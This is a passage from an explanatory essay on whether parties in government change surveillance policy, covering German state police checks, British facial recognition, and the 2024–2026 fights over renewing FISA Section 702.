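States abolished the checks much less often than they introduced them, and only Berlin did so because a new government wanted something different. A coalition of the CDU and SPD had introduced them there in 1999. In 2004 the governing coalition of the SPD and the Left Party abolished them on a motion from the opposition Greens. The Greens had a much better opportunity in Baden-Württemberg, where they led the state government with the SPD from 2011 to 2016, but they left a CDU-era law on the checks unchanged. In Schleswig-Holstein the small Pirate Party moved to abolish the checks in 2014. Parts of the governing left-wing coalition agreed but could not win majorities in their own parties, and in 2016 the state parliament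 instead required police to announce the checks in advance. Hamburg narrowed its version the same year, after a court had demanded a change.

A small party can matter as much as the one leading the government. A coalition of the CDU and the Free Democrats (FDP) governed North Rhine-Westphalia from 2005 to 2010 but did not introduce the checks. The FDP, which favours free markets and civil liberties, held the interior ministry and opposed the CDU on the issue. In several other states it voted with the left against CDU proposals. A left-right scale therefore doesn't fully capture parties' views on surveillance.

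### Restrictions on civil society in France and Britain

In *When Do Liberal Governments Restrict Civil Society?*, Bolleyer, Eick and colleagues looked for similar differences in how governments treat campaign groups, charities, unions and religious associations. They chose France and Britain because mainstream parties with liberal programmes have long governed both, which made them unlikely places to find many restrictions. They counted only measures that went beyond preventing serious harm. These included measures that limited what organisations could say or do in public, such as bans on marches, and measures that threatened their existence, such as dissolving them.

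The researchers found 89 restrictions by 17 cabinets, and nearly every cabinet had adopted some. Right-wing governments adopted them about twice as fast as left-wing ones in both countries. But both countries had right-wing governments during the pandemic, when states everywhere restricted gatherings. The last column of the table is a rough recalculation from the study's counts that leaves out the pandemic months.

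| Government | Restrictions | Published rate per year | Rate per year outside the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, left (2012–2017) | 13 | 2.17 | 2.6 |
| France, right (2017–2022) | 29 | 4.83 | 2.9 |
| Britain, left (2005–2010) | 9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Britain, right (2010–2022) | 38 | 2.92 | 2.5 |

(The published rates count a year in which power changed hands for both governments. The last column uses the months each side actually held office, so the left-wing rates rise.)

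Outside the pandemic, the difference almost disappears in France, while in Britain the right-wing rate is still about 40% higher. The numbers are small, and no left-wing government held office in either country during the pandemic, so nobody can know what one would have done. Two choices by the researchers also affect the comparison. They class President Emmanuel Macron's governments as right-wing, although he campaigned as neither left nor right. They also count bans on marches by the English Defence League, a far-right group. These bans make up many of the British restrictions, but they fit poorly with the idea of a right-wing government suppressing its opponents. Such bans could still affect everyone else, as in 2011, when one aimed at a League march stopped all demonstrations in the London borough of Tower Hamlets for 30 days.

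The parties differ more clearly in how they used crises. Of the 54 restrictions that governments adopted under acute pressure from terrorism or the pandemic, 29 had nothing to do with the crisis, and right-wing governments adopted 24 of those 29. Left-wing governments did this too. In 2016 France's Socialist government, which had declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks, banned some citizens from a protest against a labour law. In Britain only Conservative governments targeted their critics. Conservative MPs complained formally about the Runnymede Trust, a race-equality charity that had criticised a government report, and the regulator investigated the charity but did not uphold the complaint.

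### Elections and manifestos

Right-wing governments may act as they do out of conviction or because their voters reward them for it. Aksoy (2018), in *Electoral and partisan cycles in counterterrorism*, studied western European democracies from 1950 to 2004 and found that right-wing governments stepped up their action against domestic terrorism as elections approached, while left-wing governments did not. If the reason were simply that terrorists attacked more before elections, left-wing governments should have reacted too, so at least part of the difference between parties looks like a response to voters. Principles are still relevant, since parties have different voters partly because they profess different things.

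The closest test of whether parties act on their published positions comes from the European Parliament. Chiru and Stoian (2019), in *Liberty*, analysed 28 recorded votes on two EU surveillance laws. The Data Retention Directive, which the Parliament passed in December 2005, required telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for the police. The 2016 directive on passenger name records requires airlines to hand over data about their passengers. Members whose national parties gave more space to human rights in their manifestos were more likely to vote against both laws. The researchers' own summary, JCMS's *Surveillance policies and party cohesion in the European Parliament*, describes a strong association between parties' manifesto claims and their members' votes on surveillance.

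These votes are good evidence that manifestos have some bearing on what politicians do, but members of the European Parliament can keep to their principles more easily than governments can, because they do not run police forces and nobody blames them personally after an attack. A national party's attitude to European integration also predicted its members' votes better than its position between libertarian and authoritarian values, so some of those who voted no were probably objecting to the EU rather than to surveillance.

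### Labour and the Conservatives on terrorism

British terrorism law is the strongest case for the view that party makes little difference. *Is there a 'Conservative' Counter-Terrorism?* (Morgan and de Londras, 2018) compares the Labour governments of 1997 to 2010 with the Conservative-led governments of 2010 to 2017. It concludes that, on terrorism, "a change of government does not mean a change of governance". Both parties tried to stop attacks early by restricting suspects' liberty, both extended surveillance, and both grew impatient with human-rights law.

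Labour made a strong commitment to human rights when it passed the Human Rights Act in 1998, but after the attacks of September 2001 it detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial. When Britain's highest court found this incompatible with the Act, the government replaced detention with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts and could also apply to British citizens. Ministers also wanted communications companies to keep customer data for the police, but in 2001 they could get only a voluntary code through Parliament. After the London bombings of July 2005, when Britain held the EU's rotating presidency, they pressed instead for a European law, which became the Data Retention Directive.

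The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats formed a coalition government in 2010, and its 2011 review of counter-terrorism powers promised to "reverse the substantial erosion of civil liberties and roll back state intrusion". The government partly kept that promise by cutting the period for which police could hold terrorism suspects without charge from 28 days to 14 and replacing control orders with a milder system. But in 2014, after the EU's highest court struck down the directive requiring telecoms companies to retain communications data, the government hurried a replacement law through Parliament in days. In 2015 it regained the power to make suspects live up to 200 miles from home. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 gave intelligence agencies explicit authority to hack devices and to hold large datasets about people they did not suspect of anything.

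Morgan and de Londras read the statutes closely, but their comparison treats the coalition as a Conservative government with a partner, which understates the Liberal Democrats' influence. In 2013 the Liberal Democrats blocked a bill that would have made companies store much more data about their customers' internet use. After they left office following the May 2015 election, Parliament passed the 2016 Act, which contained a similar power. Labour, then in opposition, voted for it, and the House of Commons passed it at third reading by 444 votes to 69. Individual politicians could change course too. The Conservative MP David Davis and Labour's Tom Watson had challenged the 2014 law in court together, but Davis withdrew from the case in July 2016 when he joined the cabinet of Theresa May, who had been responsible for that law as home secretary.

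### How often parties keep their promises

Despite reversals like this, parties break fewer promises than many voters suppose. François Pétry and Benoît Collette (2009), in *Measuring How Political Parties Keep Their Promises*, reviewed four decades of studies from North America and Europe and found that governing parties fulfilled 67% of their election promises on average. Robert Thomson, Terry Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, checked more than 20,000 promises from 57 campaigns in 12 countries and found that parties that governed alone kept the most. In coalitions, a party was more likely to keep a promise if the head of government came from that party or if a partner had promised the same thing.

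Nobody seems to have calculated how often governments keep promises to limit surveillance, and there is reason to doubt that the rate for promises in general applies. Researchers count only promises specific enough to check, so they include a pledge to build 50 schools but not a pledge to respect privacy. They also rely on public records, which may not show whether an intelligence agency has stopped collecting a particular kind of data.

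Research regularly finds that parties keep promises to leave things as they are more often than promises to change them. Governments should therefore be much more likely to keep a promise not to introduce a surveillance power than a promise to dismantle one. The German states fit this pattern well, since left-wing governments often refused the checks and only one repealed them. Some of those governments, though, might have refused the checks even if they had not promised to.

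### Germany's 2021 promise on biometric identification

In their November 2021 coalition agreement, Germany's SPD, Greens and FDP took a stronger position against biometric surveillance than most governments ever have. They rejected biometric identification for surveillance and wanted EU law to ban biometric recognition in public places. They did not get the ban, and in early 2024 Germany joined the other member states in approving the EU's AI Act, under which police may use live facial recognition for certain listed purposes.

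The coalition then acted against the spirit of its own agreement. In August 2024 the press obtained a draft bill from the SPD-run interior ministry that would have let the federal police compare suspects' faces with photographs on the open internet. The ministry had already drafted the plan when a man stabbed three people to death at a festival in Solingen on 23 August, but the attack sped it up. Within a week the government had put internet face searches into a package of security measures. On 18 October the Bundestag, the lower house, passed the measure after the coalition parties had limited it to serious crimes. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, blocked it the same day because states led by the CDU and its Bavarian sister party thought it too weak. The coalition collapsed on 6 November.

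A defender of the coalition could say that searching the internet for a suspect's face isn't surveillance of a public place, so the coalition reinterpreted its promise rather than openly breaking it. Critics argued that such a search only works if somebody first collects and processes the faces of millions of people who are not suspects. The promise still had some effect, because the coalition never gave the federal police live facial recognition and its two smaller parties narrowed the bill. The SPD's next partners, the CDU and its sister party, had made no such promise. In 2025 the three parties agreed to allow internet face searches and to make providers store customers' internet addresses for three months. The FDP had prevented such compulsory storage while it held the justice ministry.

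### British governments on live facial recognition

London's Metropolitan Police first tried live facial recognition in 2016, under a Conservative government. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, but the judges did not forbid the technology, and Conservative ministers kept promoting it. In 2023 the policing minister urged forces to double their facial recognition searches of stored images, and in spring 2024 the government announced more money for vans with live cameras. The government also tried to abolish the office of the commissioner who oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras, but the bill lapsed when an election was called.

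Labour won the July 2024 election, and facial recognition then expanded faster. Within weeks, after riots in several English towns, the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to deploy it more widely. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* records that a year later the home secretary gave ten facial recognition vans to seven forces, and it lists 14 forces in England and Wales known to have used the technology. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tested fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. The force planned to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

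Labour took the law more seriously than its predecessors. Yvette Cooper, its home secretary in 2025, told a parliamentary committee that the police needed a new framework, Computer Weekly reported, and the government opened a public consultation on one that December. But on 26 January 2026, before the consultation closed on 12 February, her successor, Shabana Mahmood, announced that facial recognition would go to police across England and Wales. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil-liberties group, called the timing "especially egregious".

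The government published its plans on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes a law that would require independent tests for bias and require forces to have intelligence that wanted people could be in an area before using the cameras there. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The announcement also mentions £11 million to triple the number of vans. The formal reply to the consultation, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), commits the government to rules that maintain safeguards and help police adopt new surveillance technology. *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister* (Harkness, 2026), an opinion article, describes Home Office plans to use live facial recognition in immigration enforcement after a trial at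 the ferry port of Holyhead.

The Conservatives wanted to reduce oversight of live facial recognition and Labour wanted to strengthen it, but they hardly differed on whether to have the cameras. A British voter who disliked the technology could not have prevented it by switching between the two main parties. The promised safeguards were still plans in early December 2026, so they may turn out weaker or stronger than announced.

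### The Bolsheviks and the secret police

The most extreme reversal happened in Russia. The tsar's political police, the Okhrana, opened revolutionaries' letters and planted informers among them. One informer, Roman Malinovsky, rose to the Bolsheviks' Central Committee. In 1903 the party from which the Bolsheviks emerged had adopted a programme demanding inviolability of the person and the home, and unlimited freedom of speech and the press.

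The Bolsheviks took power on 7 November 1917. Two days later they issued a decree for closing hostile newspapers, which they described as temporary. On 20 December they founded a political police, the Cheka. Its first head, Felix Dzerzhinsky, had spent about 11 years in tsarist prisons and exile. The Provisional Government had already abolished the tsarist political police, the Okhrana, that spring, so the Bolsheviks built the Cheka rather than inheriting it. It soon employed many times more people than the Okhrana had.

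The Bolsheviks' own experience of being watched evidently did not stop them from using surveillance, but their ideology does not fully explain it either. The historian Peter Holquist (1997) showed in *Information Is the Alpha and Omega of Our Work* that the tsar's wartime government, the Provisional Government and the Bolsheviks' enemies in the civil war all monitored the population's mood through letters and informers. He traced these methods largely to the First World War, when states across Europe had adopted them.

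The Bolsheviks are a poor guide to what a party in a democracy will do. They had shut down the opposition press and soon governed without competitive elections, so there were few people to whom they had to justify the Cheka, their secret police. American politicians who changed sides on Section 702, the law that allowed agencies to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, did so under scrutiny from courts, rival parties and a free press.

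## Why do politicians who opposed a surveillance law defend it in office?

As a presidential candidate in 2007, Barack Obama promised to help block an early version of Section 702. Joe Biden voted against the law as a senator in 2008, and in 2024 Donald Trump told Congress to "KILL FISA", the act that contains it. All three signed renewals of Section 702 as president. One explanation is that politicians fear being blamed for the next attack if they end a surveillance programme. Another is that presidents and party leaders receive secret briefings that change their minds. The history of Section 702 fits the first explanation better, although some politicians in both parties have kept demanding limits for years.

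Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote a certification setting out how the agencies would choose their targets and search what they collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, reviewed the certification but not the individual targets. The agencies could then order American phone, email and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies get the American's messages too, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant. Congress has argued mostly about those searches.

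### The blame for ending a programme

If a president declines to renew a surveillance programme and an attack follows, opponents will say that the programme would have stopped it, and nobody will be able to prove them wrong. Keeping the programme does a little harm to many people, most of whom never learn that an official has read their messages and so never complain. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains.

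A president who thinks this way keeps the programme if

p × B > C

Here p is the chance of a serious attack during the president's term, B is the extra blame for ending the programme, and C is the political damage from keeping it. The chance p includes any attack that opponents could connect with the decision to end the programme, even one the programme would have missed.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a surveillance programme prevents no attacks, so the chance of one is 10% whether or not the president keeps it. If the president ended the programme and an attack followed, the president's approval rating would fall 20 points more than if the programme had been kept. Keeping it annoys some voters and lowers approval by 1 point. Ending it lowers approval by an expected 0.10 × 20 = 2 points, so the president keeps a useless programme. The president would end it if the chance of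 an attack were below 5%, or if a scandal raised the loss from keeping it above 2 points.

This calculation changes little if the programme works. Suppose it cuts the chance of an attack from 10% to 8%, and the president loses 5 points if an attack happens while it is in place. The expected loss is 0.10 × 25 = 2.5 points from ending the programme and 0.08 × 5 + 1 = 1.4 points from keeping it. If the programme were useless, the expected loss from keeping it would be 1.5 points. The advantage of keeping it is therefore 1.1 points if it works and 1.0 if it doesn't, so a president's decision to renew a programme is very weak evidence that it prevents attacks.

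The same reasoning can explain why people change sides when they gain power. The numbers below are invented too.

| Who decides | Chance of attack | Extra blame | Expected blame | Cost of keeping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 10% | 20 points | 2 points | 1 point | Keep |
| President after a scandal | 10% | 20 points | 2 points | 3 points | End or reform |
| One member of Congress | 10% | 2 points | 0.2 points | 1 point | Oppose |

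Few voters will blame a single member of Congress for an attack, but supporters who care about privacy will notice how that member votes on a surveillance law. If the member becomes president, these political incentives change, even if the new president values privacy as much as before.

Officials sometimes reason like this in public. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told NPR in June 2026 that a lapse in Section 702 was no "horrific risk", but that it was "irresponsible to accept any risk in this area" when Congress could avoid it (Michigan Public, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026). That argument leaves out whatever privacy Americans would gain from a lapse. Presidents seldom end such programmes, so nobody has measured how much blame would follow, but the fear of blame is enough to affect their decisions.

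### What secret briefings might change

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, has given the clearest account of the rival explanation, that politicians change their views after seeing secret intelligence. As a member of the House Judiciary Committee he had attacked the FBI's abuses. The Hill's *Johnson shifts from FISA critic to champion as Speaker* reports that in April 2024 he said a confidential briefing had given him "a different perspective" on why the law was necessary. The Speaker is one of eight congressional leaders who receive more detailed intelligence than other members. The Republican Matt Gaetz was unconvinced, and said Johnson had held his old views "like, 20 minutes ago".

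Intelligence briefings could well persuade a politician who sincerely opposed a surveillance law. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026) credits Section 702 with contributing to 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary that agencies prepare for the president. That figure shows how often analysts use the information, but not how many attacks it prevented. The agencies also choose what goes into the briefings, which gives them an advantage over critics who can't see the same material.

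The two explanations predict different behaviour. After leaving office, a politician persuaded by secret evidence should still believe it, while one who defended the law for fear of blame no longer has that reason to defend it. Secret briefings should also persuade legislators who see the evidence but don't run anything, such as members of the intelligence committees. Evidence that reading foreigners' messages is useful supports collecting them, but it doesn't show that requiring a judge's approval to search Americans' messages would do harm.

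Two official panels with access to classified information treated those last two questions separately. A review group that Obama appointed in 2013 wanted to keep Section 702 but require a warrant for most searches for Americans. In 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog inside the executive branch, also found the programme valuable, and its majority recommended that the court approve such searches, with two of its five members dissenting. Intelligence officials argue that warrants would be too slow, and the Republican Brian Fitzpatrick compared the idea to making a police officer get a warrant to look up a licence plate. Well-informed people can therefore disagree about warrants, and secret evidence explains Johnson's support for the programme better than it explains his opposition to warrants.

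### From Obama's vote to the 2024 renewal

In October 2007 Barack Obama's presidential campaign said he would support a filibuster of any bill protecting telephone companies from lawsuits over warrantless wiretapping under President George W. Bush. On 9 July 2008 he voted for a bill that gave the companies that protection and created Section 702. He had first backed an amendment to remove the protection, but it failed. He defended the bill as an imperfect compromise that put the surveillance back under a court. The Senate passed it 69 to 28. Hillary Clinton, whom Obama had beaten for the Democratic nomination a month earlier, and Joe Biden voted against it.

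Obama wasn't yet president, so the blame he faced was probably from Republicans accusing him in the general election of being weak on terrorism. Clinton no longer had a general election to worry about. Two senators' votes can't prove the blame explanation, but the difference between them is what it would predict.

As president, Obama signed a five-year renewal of the law in December 2012, after the Senate had rejected an amendment by the Democrat Ron Wyden asking for an estimate of how many Americans' communications the agencies had collected. The agencies have never given Congress a number, Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union said in States Newsroom's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (2026). That secrecy helps limit the political damage from the programme. After the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it to journalists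 in 2013, Obama promised further restrictions on searches for Americans' communications, but did not adopt his review group's proposal to require a warrant.

Trump faced the same decision in January 2018. On the morning of the House vote he wrote on Twitter that the law might have helped officials spy on his campaign, and less than two hours later he urged members to pass it. He then signed a six-year renewal, saying it was not the same law that officials had abused during the election. He was right that it was a different law, since the FBI had obtained warrants to wiretap his former adviser Carter Page under another part of FISA.

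But FBI agents did misuse Section 702. The surveillance court found that they had improperly searched the data for people arrested at Black Lives Matter protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign (The 19th, 2025). The official number of searches later fell steeply.

| Year (December to November) | FBI searches for Americans' data |
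|---|---|
| 2021 | about 3 million |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

More than half of the 2021 searches concerned possible victims of foreign hackers in a single investigation, so measuring from that year exaggerates the fall in searches. The FBI also changed its software in 2021 and 2022 so that agents no longer searched Section 702 data by default, and it required lawyers to approve large batches of searches. Its auditors found that 82% of sampled searches followed the rules before the changes and 96% did afterwards. The agencies knew at the time that the law would expire at the end of 2023 unless Congress voted to renew it. The expiry date may therefore have constrained the FBI even though Congress never let the law expire.

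Johnson brought a renewal of Section 702 to the House in April 2024. On 10 April Trump, then a candidate for president, posted his "KILL FISA" message. Two days later he told reporters he was no fan of the act but had told Republicans to do what they wanted, according to Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026). That day the House renewed Section 702 for two years by 273 votes to 147. An amendment requiring a warrant for searches of Americans' data had failed on a tie, 212 to 212, with 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats in favour, according to Communications Daily's *House Approves FISA Extension as Warrant Provision Narrowly Fails* (2024). Johnson voted against the amendment, and Washington Examiner's *Johnson catches heat for 'tiebreaker' vote on FISA warrants* (2024) reports that this angered Republicans, who pointed out that his vote would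 have passed it. Biden, whose administration had lobbied against the amendment, signed the renewal.

Supporters counted 56 reforms in the 2024 law. Civil-liberties groups said it mostly wrote existing FBI practice into statute. The law also required more kinds of companies to help with the surveillance. The search figures partly support each side. The largest fall came before the law, but searches fell by another 90% in 2024, the year it took effect. They rose by a third in 2025, though the intelligence director's annual report said they had "slightly increased". The published figures may matter less now that the oversight board, one of the bodies that could check them, has lost most of its members. Trump removed its Democrats in January 2025.

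### Tulsi Gabbard's confirmation

In December 2020, shortly before leaving Congress, Tulsi Gabbard, then a Democrat, introduced a bill to repeal Section 702. She later left the party and endorsed Trump, who chose her as director of national intelligence. In January 2025, while her confirmation was still in doubt, she called the law crucial and said it "must be safeguarded", as Cohen and Lillis reported in *Tulsi Gabbard changes tone on surveillance powers she once sought to dismantle*. She said that reforms since her time in Congress had addressed her concerns.

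Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, challenged that explanation at the committee's *Open Hearing* (2025). The reforms became law in April 2024, and Warner reminded Gabbard that in May 2024 she had said on a podcast that the new law had made a bad problem "many, many times worse". He asked which reforms had changed her mind, and she did not name one before he cut her off.

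Gabbard said she changed her position because of the 2024 reforms, which were public, though a briefing might have influenced her, since she met the outgoing director on the day she announced the change. The timing suggests that she did so because she needed senators' votes. At the hearing, Republican Senator Susan Collins told her that the committee did not want to call her back after a terrorist attack to ask how the agencies had missed it.

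She kept one part of her old position. When Wyden asked whether agencies should generally need a warrant to search for Americans, she said yes, with exceptions for emergencies. When the Republican John Cornyn pressed her on it, she said the decision would be up to Congress. The Senate confirmed her in February 2025.

The confirmation process can also produce this pattern without changing anyone's mind, because senators can reject a nominee who wants to end the programme. Kash Patel, Trump's nominee to run the FBI, had criticised its use of Section 702, and according to Roll Call's *Senators use confirmation hearings to press views on spy authority* (2025), senators were likely to question him about it too.

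### Trump's demand for a clean extension

In March 2026, with the law due to expire on 20 April, Trump asked Congress to extend it for 18 months without changes. In April, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, he wrote that he was willing to risk giving up his own rights as a citizen for the sake of the armed forces, which he said desperately needed the law.

Trump's record is the best single test of the two explanations, because he held office, lost it and regained it. He signed a renewal in 2018, called for the law's destruction in 2024 and demanded its renewal in 2026. He had received four years of presidential briefings before he wrote "KILL FISA" in 2024, so if secret evidence had persuaded him in 2018, he should have remembered it. New evidence, for example about the war with Iran, may have persuaded him again in 2026, and his post that year did praise the law's value on the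 battlefield. His softer remark two days after "KILL FISA" also suggests the slogan overstated his position.

Another possible explanation for Trump's changes of position is that politicians object less to a power than to the people who hold it. Biden's appointees controlled the FBI in 2024, and Trump's controlled it in 2026. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, voted for the warrant amendment in 2024 but supported extending the law without changes in 2026. He said that the 2024 reforms had worked, and the fall in searches gives him some support, but his change also coincided with the change of president.

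### The 2026 votes and the lapse

Despite Trump's support, Johnson postponed a vote in March and lost two in the early hours of 17 April, after the president had invited reluctant Republicans to the White House. Details of the votes come from the Washington Examiner's *The weekslong FISA battle that ended in an overnight defeat* (2026), Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026) and The Washington Times (2026), among others.

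| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Vote | Republicans against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | House: five years, with limited changes | Failed, 200–220 | 12 |
| 17 April | House: 18 months, no changes | Failed, 197–228 | 20 |
| 29 April | House: three years, with limited changes | Passed, 235–191 | 22 |
| 30 April | House: 45 days, no changes | Passed, 261–111 | – |
| 5 June | Senate: motion to take up a long renewal | Failed, 47–52 | – |
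| 11 June | House: extension to 2 July | Failed, 198–218 | 19 |

After the defeats of 17 April, Congress extended the law for ten days. The House then passed a three-year bill that would have required a lawyer's approval for targeted reviews of Americans' information and a written justification for each search, and set a penalty of up to five years in prison for deliberate misuse. Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) explains that the Senate refused the bill because House conservatives had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency.

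The 45-day extension depended on a deal with Wyden. He stopped opposing it after the Intelligence Committee's two leaders agreed to press the administration to publish the surveillance court's 17 March opinion within 15 days (Nextgov, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026). In their letter to the administration, they wrote only that they expected this to happen. By early December the administration had still not published the opinion.

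By the start of June the parties were moving towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, to replace Gabbard temporarily as intelligence director. Pulte had used his housing post to attack people Trump regarded as enemies, and Democrats feared he would use intelligence in the same way. They refused to extend the law unless Trump withdrew him. Trump would not, and said, "We can't let them extort us." On 11 June he nominated a prosecutor, Jay Clayton, as permanent director, but still intended Pulte to serve in the meantime. All but seven House Democrats voted against a three-week extension that day. The law expired at the end of 12 June, its first lapse since 2008.

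Senators had already begun assigning blame. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, warned that a lapse could be fatal. The Senate Republican Leader's office (2026) complained that the programme would shut down just as hundreds of thousands of visitors arrived for the football World Cup. Hamadanchy thought supporters of the law were exaggerating the danger to get members to vote for a bill they disliked.

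### Why collection has continued

The danger was smaller than these warnings suggested, because the law had a transition rule. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any order or authorisation in force when the law expired stays in force until its expiry date. The court had approved a one-year certification in March 2026, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Companies must still hand over data, and the court can fine them $250,000 a day if they refuse. In 2008 the court upheld its power to enforce orders under similar wording after an earlier surveillance law expired.

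After March the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, and probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. The court normally grants a few hundred such orders a year, whereas the agencies targeted roughly 350,000 people under Section 702. A week before the lapse, Cotton and another Republican committee chairman, Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies prepare, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. It isn't clear whether the administration could lawfully replace the whole programme that way.

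The transition rule also helps to explain why Democrats who had called the law vital let it expire. Because collection continued after the lapse, they could expect little blame for an attack in the summer of 2026. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had said in March that expiry would put Americans "at severe risk". In June he joined other Democratic leaders in refusing to renew the law without significant reforms. By November he was pressing for renewal again.

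### Renewal before the new Congress

The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections gave Himes a reason to hurry. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that he told The Hill Congress should renew the law before the new members arrive in January 2027, because afterwards it would be "a very different 702". The Republican senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In December 2023, Congress used the defence bill to extend the law for four months. Warner also supports renewal before January, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

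Himes's argument doesn't fit the blame explanation very well. The new Congress would still have more than two months to renew the law before collection stops, so waiting wouldn't necessarily cause a gap. Himes seems to want to keep the law largely as it is, and to fear that his own party will change it. Some politicians defend surveillance because they believe in it.

The intelligence director, the attorney general and the head of the CIA wrote to Congress in November that a delay in renewing the surveillance law would put lives at risk. On 12 November, more than 25 civil-society groups wrote to oppose using the defence bill to renew it. Common Dreams' *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (2026) reported on 7 December that dozens of House members from both parties had asked their leaders for a separate vote, so that Congress could consider privacy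 reforms first. Congress had not renewed the law by then.

### The holdouts in both parties

Wyden has sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee since 2001 and has seen much of the secret evidence for the programme. He voted against the law in 2008 and has demanded warrants under presidents of both parties. He says he wants to keep the programme with better protection for Americans, so the briefings may well have persuaded him that it is useful. He still opposes letting the FBI search its data without a judge's approval.

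Republicans Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Andy Harris of Maryland, who leads the House Freedom Caucus, voted against Trump's clean extension even though their own party now controlled the FBI. The five-year bill included what its sponsors called a warrant requirement. Massie thought it "probably worse than nothing", and the Democrat Jim McGovern pointed out that it only repeated the FBI's existing right to seek a warrant. In 2024, 84 Democrats voted for warrants against the wishes of the Biden administration. These members opposed a president of their own party, which is hard to explain by loyalty or by trust in whoever held power.

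The twenty Republicans' votes are weaker evidence of principle than they seem. Individual members run little risk of blame after an attack, and some represent voters who dislike the FBI, so the invented member of Congress in the earlier table would have voted the same way. The twenty could defeat a president's bill only because the Republican majority was so small that Johnson could lose no more than two of his members when every Democrat was present and opposed.

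Even so, the holdouts prevented every long renewal in the spring and forced Johnson to offer limits that Trump had not wanted. It is less certain that they caused the lapse. *Beyond Pulte, Congress Cannot Renew Spy Law Without Reforms* (2026), from the Brennan Center, which campaigns for warrants, argues that the dispute over Pulte was only part of the reason. But a compromise without warrants was close before Trump chose Pulte, and most of the Democrats who then changed their votes were objecting to him having control of the data. In April, 42 of them had voted to renew the law for three years.

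## How much do security agencies decide for themselves?

Security agencies decide many details of surveillance themselves, and some have broken their rules for years before any outsider noticed. But in most documented cases, elected politicians had authorised the surveillance, funded it or chosen not to examine it closely. The agencies' independence explains the rule-breaking better than the existence of the programmes.

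### The principal–agent problem

When one person delegates work to another, economists call the first the principal and the second the agent. Someone who takes a noisy car to a garage is a principal, and the mechanic is the agent. The owner wants a cheap repair, but the mechanic earns more from an expensive one. Only the mechanic knows whether the gearbox is broken, and the owner can't watch the work. Owners protect themselves by getting a second opinion, checking the garage's reputation or threatening to go elsewhere.

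Governments find it hard to check what their security agencies tell them. Agency staff know what threats there are, understand the systems and hold the secrets. When they tell a minister that a programme is vital, the minister can seldom ask an independent expert, because few outsiders have clearance. Results help little, since nobody can count the attacks a programme prevented.

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that legislators rarely search agencies for problems. Instead, they wait for a "fire alarm", meaning a complaint from citizens, companies or journalists, before they act. This saves time and works well enough for farm subsidies or pollution, but it fails for secret surveillance, because people who don't know that an agency holds their phone records cannot complain.

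Secrecy also weakens penalties. An agency gains from breaking a rule if

b > q × F

Here b is what the forbidden act is worth to the agency, q is the chance that overseers discover it, and F is the penalty. If, to use invented numbers, b is 1 and overseers discover 20% of breaches, any penalty above 5 will deter the agency. If secrecy cuts the chance of discovery to 2%, the penalty has to exceed 50. The formula assumes that the agency knows it is breaking a rule, which is a poor assumption in several of the cases below.

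Voters are principals too, and politicians are their agents. A president and an agency may agree on a programme and hide it from everyone else. A politician may also prefer to know little about a programme, because that makes it easier to escape blame for it.

### Glennon's double government

The legal scholar Michael Glennon thinks the agencies' advantage is so large that elections hardly affect security policy. His *National Security and Double Government* (2014) adapts an idea from the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot, who held that the monarchy and the House of Lords impressed the British public while the cabinet and the House of Commons governed. In Glennon's version, Congress, the courts and the presidency now impress the public. He calls them "Madisonian", after James Madison, who helped to write the constitution. He calls the network that makes policy "Trumanite", after Harry Truman,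 who signed the law creating the CIA in 1947 and secretly set up the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1952.

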